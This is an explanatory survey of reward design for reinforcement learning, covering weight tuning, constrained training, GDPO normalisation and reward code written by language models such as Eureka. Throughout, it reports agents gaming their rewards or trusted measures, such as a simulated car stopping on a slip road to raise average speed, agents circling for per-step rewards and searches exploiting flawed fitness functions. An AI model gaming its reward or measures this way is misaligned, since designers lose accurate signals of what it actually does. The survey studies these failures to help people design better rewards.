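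(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / total pairs

The score is 1 if the person and the reward agree on how to rank every pair of options, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For example, suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The four options (a safe arrival, a parked car, a crash and the car that crashes on 10% of its trips) form six pairs. The person and the reward disagree about the parked car and the risky car but agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

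Some earlier measures compare a proposed reward with the true one, which designers usually don't have. Others give only a yes-or-no answer. The coefficient requires only human preferences and measures how closely the reward agrees with them. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the compared episodes start from the same distribution of states.

In a test on the Hungry Thirsty task, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's true objective. A real expert's preferences would probably be less consistent, which would make the coefficient less useful.

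Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on a harder task. Eleven practitioners set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. They tried to match the preferences one author had given between clips in 148 pairs of videos. Five participants saw the returns of each pair, and the other six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time in the first group and 63% of the time in the second.

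The standard weights for the same eight terms gave a success rate of 100%, so once again the terms were adequate and the weights caused the failures. Five of the 11 rewards produced no landings on the pad. Two of those five had the wrong sign on distance, which rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and a third gave 20 points for crashing. The other two had no such obvious mistake. One of them, reward A in the table, closely resembles reward B, which succeeded every time.

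| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one unit closer to the pad | 1 | 1 |
| Gaining one unit of speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilting one unit further | −1 | −0.1 |
| A leg touching the ground | 1 | 1 |
| Each step with the side engine on | −0.1 | 0 |
| Each step with the main engine on | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment coefficient | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Landings on the pad | 0% | 100% |

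The engine penalty may explain the difference. At 0.1 points per step, it adds up to 20 points over 200 steps with one engine on, as much as the difference between a safe landing and a crash. The weights on tilt and speed also differed, so this is a guess. It would be the same kind of mistake as in Hungry Thirsty, where a per-step value that looked harmless became large over an episode.

Reward A also had the higher coefficient. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a reward can rank most pairs correctly and still misrank the few that matter most. It also covers only recorded episodes, while training searches for new ones. A high coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to maximise, though a low one is a useful warning.

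The benefit of showing people the coefficient is also uncertain, because the groups were small. In the group without it, four people had no successful landings and one had a 99% success rate, so a single person accounts for the whole 20% average. Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, with or without the coefficient, so the researchers tried learning the weights directly from the preferences. Participants also had to tune the weights without training any agents, because training would have taken too long for the study. Designers can normally watch agents learn, and no study has yet compared using the coefficient with doing that.

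## Experiments on tuning the weights

Every tuning method repeats two steps. An agent trains on the weighted sum, and then a person or program scores it on another measure, which we can call the trusted measure, and uses the result to choose new weights. The trusted measure may be a success rate, a second reward, a limit on collisions or someone's opinion of a video. Tuning improves the agent only by that measure. If an agent can game the measure, thorough tuning is more likely to find weights that lead it to do so.

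### Sweeps and evolutionary search

In a hand sweep, the designer trains an agent, changes a weight, trains another agent and keeps the better setting. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay fixed. With a five-term reward, trying five values for each of the other four weights takes 5⁴ = 625 training runs. Changing one weight at a time takes only 17 runs but misses settings that work only in combination.

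Evolutionary search automates the sweep. A program trains a group of agents with different reward weights, scores them all on the trusted measure, drops the worst, and copies the best with small random changes to those weights.

A search that keeps the best of many agents also favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 agents all have a true success rate of 80%, and the program tests each on 50 episodes. The best of them will usually score above 90%. Testing the winner again on new episodes corrects this error, but it doesn't help if the measure itself is wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as a mixture:

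measured score = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The same formula can describe a flawed trusted measure. If α is 0.8, an agent with a true quality of 0.8 and a spurious score of 0.1 gets a measured score of 0.66. An agent trained with different weights, with a true quality of 0.7 and a spurious score of 0.9, gets 0.74. The search therefore picks the worse agent, and more test episodes would not correct the error because it comes from the measure itself.

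### A language model against a human expert

A person or a language model can use judgement to choose the next weights. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a racing game. People had already written the reward terms, which covered speed, leaving the track, position on the road and following a set path. In each round, OpenAI's o3 model proposed weights, an agent trained with them, and the model received a short text summary of the results. A human expert did the same job from the same kind of summary, and neither the expert nor the model saw the car drive.

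| Round | Laps completed, language model's weights | Laps completed, expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the model's starting point as 9%, but its results table has 12.4%. The model reached 74% after only one round of feedback, then improved slowly to 80%. The expert made larger changes, peaked at 94%, and then changed the weights so much that half the drives timed out. A designer would keep the best weights found, so the fair comparison is between 80% and 94%.

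The experiment used one expert, one model and one track. Each percentage comes from 250 test drives, which is enough to measure a trained agent fairly precisely. But another agent trained with the same weights might have done better or worse, so some of the variation between rounds could be due to chance.

The trusted measures were the summary statistics, such as completed laps, time off the road and speed. If the car had found a trick that the game counted as a completed lap, these numbers would have improved, and neither tuner could have noticed the trick from the text.

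### How exact the weights have to be

The largest sweep of this kind suggests that many choices of weights work. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. One training run could take 12 to 72 hours, so the sweep of 625 runs described above would take a single machine between ten months and five years. In the main task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward was a bonus for pressing the right button, minus penalties for distance from it and for effort.

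Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%. At 0.25 or below, the arm usually approached the button without pressing it. The main drawback of a large bonus was slower learning. Training took about 12 million steps to settle with a weight of 8, and 24 million with a weight of 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 made little difference to success.

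Effort weights had a clearer upper limit. With the bonus at 8 and the distance weight at 1, effort weights of about 2 or more tended to reduce success. Above 10, three of the four effort formulas failed, and the arm either could not do the task or could press only the nearest button. An arm that never moves incurs almost no effort penalty, so a large weight favours staying still. The fourth formula, which penalised only the squared muscle signals, worked over the widest range of weights.

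Removing a term hurt performance more than changing its weight did. Without the distance penalty, the arm learned to press only one button most of the time, and a larger bonus didn't help. Without the bonus, it found the right button but only touched it from the side.

How often the agent receives a reward term also matters. In a task where the finger had to follow a moving target, the agent got the bonus at every step the finger was on the target. A weight of 8, which worked well for pressing buttons, made tracking worse.

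Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a distance term and a bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movement is unstable. They tested this advice on two new tasks. In a typing task, the agent's error rate fell below 10% after 2 million steps, compared with 5 million steps and a staged training programme in an earlier study. In the other task, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. It succeeded every time, but only 40% of the time without the bonus and never without the distance terms.

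They judged the policies by success rates and by watching videos. The videos showed that some agents pressed the red button with the back of the hand, often after several attempts. The success rate included these presses, although the simulation was meant to reproduce how people move.

### Wrong weights, wrong terms and stronger agents

Weights that work for one agent may fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained increasingly large neural networks on the proxies and, because they knew the true reward, could check whether it fell.

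| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different terms for the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| Measured in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, a car had to join a motorway. The true reward included commute times, but the proxy used average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic move faster and raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

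The table suggests that wrong terms are more dangerous than wrong weights, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose how wrong to make each weight, and a small error does less harm than a missing term. The count also depends on how the agent becomes stronger. One proxy in the video game put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger networks did no harm with this proxy, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

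Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward usually rose and fell together across episodes, even when training on the proxy did harm. As with the alignment coefficient, a good match on existing episodes doesn't make a reward safe to maximise.

They tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had checked. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. The experiments used small networks by today's standards, and later work has looked for warning signs in language models. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that the number of turns a search agent took became erratic about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. Verma suggests raising an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number of turns, a rule of thumb based on a handful of runs. Such an alarm can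 catch a failure during training, but it can't predict what a larger model will do with the same reward.

### Learning the weights in an outer loop

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, replace the separate runs of a sweep with a calculation. The designer supplies a primary reward that states the goal and an auxiliary reward that offers advice. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

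r = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × r_primary + φ₃(s) × r_auxiliary

Here φ₂ and φ₃ are weights that can differ from state to state, and φ₁ is an extra term that the method learns for itself. An inner loop trains a policy on this reward. An outer loop then scores the policy by the primary reward alone and works out how each weight should change:

effect of a weight on the score = (effect of the policy on the score) × (effect of the weight on the policy)

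The second factor is the hard one to compute because a weight affects the policy throughout training. BARFI estimates it once training has settled, by working out how far the policy would shift if the weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights and resumes training from the current policy. The outer loop also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, because such rewards give the agent prompt feedback.

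In a pole-balancing test with a maximum score of 500, plain addition scored 499 and BARFI 487 when the advice was helpful. When the advice favoured a bad policy, plain addition scored 9 and BARFI 476. In a grid world, the agent got 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the centre square, so going back and forth through the centre could score more than finishing. BARFI learned to penalise the centre. On a simulated running robot, BARFI kept learning after the researchers multiplied the control cost by four, while the ordinary methods made no progress.

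The robot result is a success only if the control cost is meant just to guide learning and is not part of the goal. BARFI also relies entirely on the primary reward. If that reward were the game score of the boat that circled a lagoon, the outer loop would tune the weights to help the boat circle faster.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may know that one collision per 1,000 trips is acceptable without knowing how many points a collision should cost. In that case, the designer can set the limit and let training find the weight. Write J_task for a policy's expected task return, J_cost for its expected number of collisions and d for the limit. The problem is to maximise J_task while keeping J_cost at or below d. The usual method combines the two with a multiplier λ (lambda), which can't be negative:

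L = J_task − λ(J_cost − d)

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. The agent changes its policy to raise L, while the training software changes λ to lower it. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_cost − d), so a downhill step of size η (eta) gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_cost − d))

The multiplier rises while there are too many collisions and falls while there are fewer than the limit allows. Multiplying out the bracket in L gives

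J_task − λJ_cost + λd

The last part doesn't depend on the policy, so at any moment the agent is maximising J_task − λJ_cost, a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −λ, where the limit determines λ.

Suppose driving at speed v earns v points and causes v²/100 collisions per 1,000 trips. The agent's best speed is then 50/λ, where λ is the multiplier. With a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips, a step size of 0.5 and a starting multiplier of 2, training goes as follows.

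| Round | λ | Best speed | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25.0 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 10.8 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 10.6 | 1.13 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

The designer did not have to guess the value of 5. If collisions became twice as likely at every speed, λ would adjust until the car drove at a speed of about 7.1, where it would again cause one collision per 1,000 trips. But the car exceeds the collision limit throughout this training run, which matters if it is learning on real roads.

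Constraints also share a weakness of weighted sums. In the three-car example from the theory of weighted sums, the speed and safety scores are (10, 0) for the reckless car, (0, 10) for the parked one and (4, 4) for the careful driver. Suppose the designer requires an average safety score of at least 4. No value of the multiplier λ makes the careful driver best, and λ hovers around 1, where the agent switches between the other two. Driving recklessly 60% of the time and parking for the rest meets the requirement, with an average safety of 4 and an average speed of 6.

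The trusted measure here is the collision count. The robot vacuum with no bumpers on its back would meet any collision limit by driving backwards. Its recorded collisions would fall to zero, and λ would then shrink to zero too.

### Why the written weight can mislead

If every attempt earns the same amount on a reward term, the term's weight has no effect on training. A term's effective weight is therefore roughly its written weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores across attempts. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies its effective weight by 100. A term's effective weight can also fall during training, if the agent masters the term and its scores stop varying.

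Language model training often uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It adds up each response's reward terms, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that groups with different totals can get the same advantages. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one response meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response meets both, the advantages are the same.

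NVIDIA's GDPO normalises each term separately, then applies the weights and adds the results. In the second case, the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 before a final rescaling across the whole batch. In five runs of training a small model to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The model used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

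Separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and only one response, a correct one, is too long. In a plain sum with equal weights, that response and a wrong but short one both get 1 point. Under GDPO, correctness is worth 0.97 above or below average, but the long response loses 3.75 for its length because long responses are rare in this group. It ends at about −2.8, below a wrong short response at about −0.7, which a designer who set equal weights might not expect.

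### A case where changing the weight hardly helped

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Length is much easier to control than correctness. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. To prioritize correctness in the larger model, they lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

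The trade-off that the weight sets between length and correctness may explain why. At a weight of 0.5, a long answer increases the expected reward only if the extra length raises the chance of being correct by more than 50 percentage points, and few problems allow a gain that large. At 0.25, the gain only has to exceed 25 points.

The researchers then gave the length point only when the answer was also correct.

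| Training | Correct on AIME | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under the new rule, a short wrong answer earns nothing. If a short answer has a 5% chance of being right and a long one has a 15% chance, the long answer has the higher expected reward, which was impossible under the plain sum at any of the tested weights. Lowering the weight also steadily allowed more long answers. In this experiment, the designers had to change how the terms combined before tuning the weights worked as intended.

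Verma reports testing four versions of a method also called GDPO on a search agent, using the five reward terms described earlier. The method is Verma's own variant and differs from NVIDIA's GDPO, though both normalise each term separately. None of the versions beat a single combined reward that counted good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma attributes this to correlation between the terms: a thorough search improves grounding but also takes more actions, so the separate signals partly cancelled.

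Another explanation, also in Verma's notes on the runs, is that the method diluted the signal for correctness. After normalisation, five terms with equal weights all have the same spread, so the most important one no longer stands out. The runs don't show which explanation is right, because one version ran out of memory, another was unstable, and the results table has no accuracy figures for either of the first two. This evidence is too weak to support Verma's conclusion that the approach doesn't work for this task. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version to train the same kind of agent.

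### Changing the weights during training

If a model learns early in training to keep its answers short, further training on length is largely wasted. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) proposes two ways to redirect that effort.

In the first experiment, the designer sets weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity. After each training step, the software tests the model on separate validation problems and checks whether the model has reached a trade-off that no earlier version matched. If so, it multiplies the next rewards by up to 2, and if not, by 0.5. This method was compared with using the same weights without the multiplier, across three training algorithms and three sets of weights. The multiplier improved all three measures in four of the nine comparisons and made at least one measure worse in the other five.

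This method multiplies every reward term by the same factor, so despite the paper's title, it doesn't change the exchange rates between terms. Its effect is more like changing the size of the training step. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel the factor, so the differences in the GRPO comparisons may be due to chance.

The second method does change the weights, estimating how much learning on each objective contributes to overall improvement and shifting weight towards the objectives that contribute most. On a set of mathematics problems, it found better combinations of accuracy, length and clarity than three fixed weightings did. It needs no preferences from the designer, which is convenient but risky, because the objective that is easiest to improve may not be the most important.

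Simple rules scored all three objectives in both training and validation. Testing on new problems shows whether the model has merely memorised answers, but not whether it has learned to satisfy the clarity rule without being clear, because validation uses the same rule.

### Seeing which term drives a decision

Most of these methods treat the agent as a black box. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look inside by having the agent learn a separate Q-value, or estimate of future return, for each reward term. An average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

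Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

as long as all the estimates assume the same policy. Suppose a car is approaching an amber light and has these estimates, with weights included:

| Term | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions | −6 | −1 |
| Staying in lane | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 59 |

The progress and collision terms favor different actions, and the collision term determines which one the agent chooses. The lane-keeping term is by far the largest, but it doesn't affect the choice because both actions earn the same lane reward. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a term's influence by how much the agent's choice would change if the term were removed. A designer who looked only at the total for each term might tune the lane weight first, even though it makes no difference at this light.

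Learning several estimates is harder than learning one, and a simple version of the method did worse than the standard algorithm. After two corrections, it did about as well as the standard algorithm across eight simulated tasks. The researchers also used the method to find reward terms that discouraged exploration, and then introduced those terms gradually.

The estimates don't include the weights, so the designer can see immediately how new weights would change the agent's next choice. But the estimates are still based on the old policy, so a large change in the weights needs more training. The estimates also can't reveal a faulty measurement. For example, the reversing vacuum would correctly predict that it will record no collisions, even if it hits things.

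### Treating the chosen weights as evidence

After all this tuning, the designer's weights may still be right only for the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore have the agent treat the weights as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

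P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The agent applies Bayes' rule to this formula to work out which true weights are plausible.

In one example, a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The chosen reward gives lava a weight of zero, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through. Because training included no lava, lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 would all have produced the same behaviour there. The choice of zero is no evidence about lava, and a robot that accounts for this remains as uncertain about its weight as it was at the start. If it also plans cautiously, giving more attention to the worse possibilities, it goes around the lava.

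The same reasoning applies when two sensors always agreed in training and later disagree. Training doesn't show which one the designer meant to reward, so the agent heads for a target that both sensors detect. In small grid worlds, this approach did much better than taking the reward literally. But an agent that assumes the worst about everything new may avoid useful routes.

The method assumes that the designer judged the agent's behaviour in training correctly. This is a weaker assumption than trusting the weights everywhere, but it can still be wrong. If the designer approved weights because of a misleading success rate, the agent will treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) addresses part of this problem by modelling how people arrive at a reward, including their mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do. Its algorithms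 then query the user to find out what they originally intended.

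## Experiments with reward code written by language models

Tuning the weights doesn't change the reward terms themselves, but a language model can write the whole formula, including the terms, the weights and how they combine. In experiments since 2023, such reward code has often trained simulated robots as well as expert-written rewards have, and sometimes better. But many individual attempts fail, and some repeat the mistakes that human designers made in the 1990s.

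### One round of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The system first gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The code contains the names of quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some crashed, but in every task at least one of the first 16 ran.

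The software trains a policy with each candidate and scores it with a fitness function, a measure of success that people supply for the task. It then writes a report on the best candidate, listing the value of each reward term and the fitness score at several points during training. A term that stays flat, for example, indicates that the agent isn't learning from it. GPT-4 is given the report and the winning code, and writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

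Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so each final reward is the best of up to 400 candidates. Revision improved the results, as two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than 32 first attempts. Leaving the values of the separate terms out of the report lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks used for this test.

One published example is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added a term for the orientation to a term equal to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the agent earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced the distance term with one that rises as the fingers get closer. Another change added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

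penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5)) if the spin is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

This formula mistakenly shrinks the penalty as excessive spin increases. The penalty is about 0.12 points per step at a spin of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5, so an agent that is already spinning the object too fast can reduce the penalty by spinning it faster. Choosing candidates by fitness removes a mistake like this only if the mistake lowers the fitness score.

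### What Eureka's scores measure

Eureka's rewards did better than the human-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks. The human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks. On 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, the score was the success rate. The other nine tasks used different units, so Ma and colleagues reported

(Eureka's score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|

where the sparse score comes from training on the fitness function alone. If the three scores are 8 for Eureka, 6 for the human reward and 2 for the sparse one, the result is 6/4 = 1.5, an improvement of 50%. A task on which the human reward barely beats the sparse one can therefore raise the average a great deal. The average improvement that Ma and colleagues report is 52%.

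Eureka used the same fitness function to choose the winning reward and to evaluate it. As with the trusted measures in the tuning experiments, the search can therefore find rewards that exploit flaws in the fitness function. Eureka's results show that generated rewards are good at raising a measure that people supplied, but not how often the trained agents gamed that measure.

One of Ma and colleagues' tests shows that the fitness function did not capture everything people wanted from a running robot. For a simulated humanoid that had to run, they replaced the automatic report with written comments from a person who watched it. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of the one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran a bit slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable.

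The comparison with human rewards is also somewhat uneven. Ma and colleagues kept training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human rewards, which favours those rewards. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards with those settings and keep the best, while each human reward stayed as published. Booth and colleagues' survey suggests that human designers also work by trial and error, so part of Eureka's advantage may come from more trials.

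### Human feedback and ready-made terms

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses feedback from a person where Eureka uses a fitness function. GPT-4 receives an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and an expert's compact description of the robot and objects in Python code. If the reward code it writes crashes, the software returns the error message to GPT-4. This cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. After training, a person can watch videos of the robot and say in ordinary language what is wrong.

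In one case, a four-legged robot told to lie down lay the wrong way up. A person then specified which way its torso should face, and the next reward produced the right position. A fitness function that checked only the height of the body would have accepted either position. However, the feedback experiments were small, covering one task for a robot arm and one for the four-legged robot, and Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves. On the arm's cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor.

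Without any feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. When GPT-4 had no example to follow, it tended to add the rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting an object into one sum. When given an expert's reward for a similar task, it wrote conditions that separated these stages more clearly, which helped robots learn to lift and pick up cubes better. In a door-opening task, however, an example led it to leave out the term for how far the door had moved.

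Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, gives the model much less freedom. According to Ma and colleagues, one language model fills in a template that describes the motion in words, and a second turns the description into calls to human-written reward terms and sets their parameters. The original system then planned the robot's movements with a physics model instead of training a policy.

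Ready-made terms prevent some errors, such as a distance term with the wrong sign, but limit which rewards can be written. Ma and colleagues adapted the method for training and supplied terms from the human-written rewards where they could. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on robot-hand tasks. Xie and colleagues could apply it to only two tasks in one of their benchmarks, because its terms treated each object as a single point, which doesn't work for objects such as chairs.

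### Choosing between candidates

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, so it can discard a poor one that needed only a small fix. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. The software repeatedly chooses a promising branch and asks the model for a particular kind of change. It may ask the model to add or remove a term, adjust the weights, reuse terms from other successful rewards, use the branch's history, or try something unlike anything in the tree.

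The search chooses the branch with the highest value of

value + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + forecast)

Here the value reflects the fitness scores of a reward and its revisions, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number to this branch. The forecast is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce expert behaviour. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

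Suppose the parent has had nine visits. Branch A has a value of 0.8 and six visits, branch B has a value of 0.5 and one visit, and their forecasts are equal. At λ = 0.5, B scores about 1.57 and A about 1.24, so the search tries B, the less-visited branch. At λ = 0.1, A scores about 0.89 and B about 0.71, so the search picks A.

Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on 17 control tasks. But the fitness function still guides the search, so these results have the same limit as Eureka's.

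In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question whether an early test can identify the best reward. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared the results on the same task measure. The ranking of the rewards was unstable when the agent was weak, and became informative only once the agent had reached a certain skill level, which varied by task.

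The main task was FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet. Training from the start on the reward closest to the task gave an average peak success rate of 22% and an average final rate of 2%. Starting with a reward that gave denser guidance and then switching to the one closest to the task raised the peak to 39% and the final rate to 16%. Doubling the length of this first stage gave a peak of 23% and a final rate of 9%. Each average comes from eight runs, whose results varied widely.

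The same short warm-up raised the peak from 15% to 21% with one set of rewards written by language models and from 21% to 64% with another. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed schedule suits every set. The reward that does best in an early comparison may therefore be the wrong choice for longer training. Similarly, Pan and colleagues' proxies did harm only once the agent was strong enough.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) criticizes Eureka for still needing a person to define success. In Cardenoso and Caarls's system, the language model reads a description of the machine and the goal, writes its own performance measures and uses them to rank the rewards it generates. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so finding a good one took several runs.

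Using the same language model to write both the reward and the measure of success saves work but removes an independent check. If the model misunderstands the goal, it can make the same mistake in both, and searching through more candidate rewards won't correct it. The same risk applies when a language model writes a rubric and also judges the answers.

### Thirteen tasks with generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues studied why generated rewards go wrong in 13 simulated environments: nine grid worlds, two tasks in which an arm reaches for a target, and two in which a robot runs or hops. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, wrote the rewards. Most conditions had ten training runs, each with a newly generated reward.

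They compared agents trained with no shaping, with a reward from a single request to the model (one-shot code), with a reward that the model revised after short trials, and with a reward written by a person. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 training episodes for six of the tasks.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Refined code | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
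| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The larger version is too hard to learn from the final reward alone, and one-shot code helped a great deal on average. The smaller version is easy without shaping, and one-shot code made performance worse. One-shot code also did worse than no shaping on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava. Human-written shaping wasn't always better. It gave the lowest success rate of the four on FourRooms and did about as well as one-shot code on KeyCorridor.

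The 58.3% average on the larger DoorKey combines rewards that worked with rewards that didn't. The standard deviation across runs was 47 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average. To see whether the rewards or luck in training caused this spread, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each. They attribute 96% of the variation to the choice of reward, with a confidence interval of 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor, the estimate was 50%, with an interval of 0% to 90%.

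### Reward flooding

One of the most damaging faults they found was reward flooding, in which small rewards for ordinary steps outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One reward function for the larger DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. Fifty steps forward earned 1 point, the most the agent could get for reaching the goal. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a per-step reward above 0.01 can make lingering more valuable than finishing.

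Another common fault was reward code that didn't match the environment. In these grid worlds, for example, action 0 means "turn left", but some rewards treated the action numbers as compass directions. These errors came largely from missing information. When the prompt fully described the actions and the available data, none of the accepted rewards used an invalid action or a variable that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues also found a few rewards whose bonuses were too small to guide the agent, though these were hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures.

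Their refinement method tests each reward in a trial of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the software warns the model of possible reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then receives its previous code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version, up to three times.

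In one run on the larger DoorKey, the first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. Training with this reward gave a success rate of 29%. The language model then removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further across the grid than before, which raised the rate to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and the door, along with more rewards for exploring, raised it to 78%.

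The final version also dropped the repeated exploration bonuses. It kept one-time rewards for progress on the task and a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. The agent trained on this version succeeded in 99% of episodes.

Refined rewards also benefited from up to 1,500 extra episodes in the trials. When agents with one-shot code got the same number of extra episodes, their success stayed at 58% on the larger DoorKey but rose from 31% to 55% on KeyCorridor. More training may therefore explain part of the gain from refinement on KeyCorridor.

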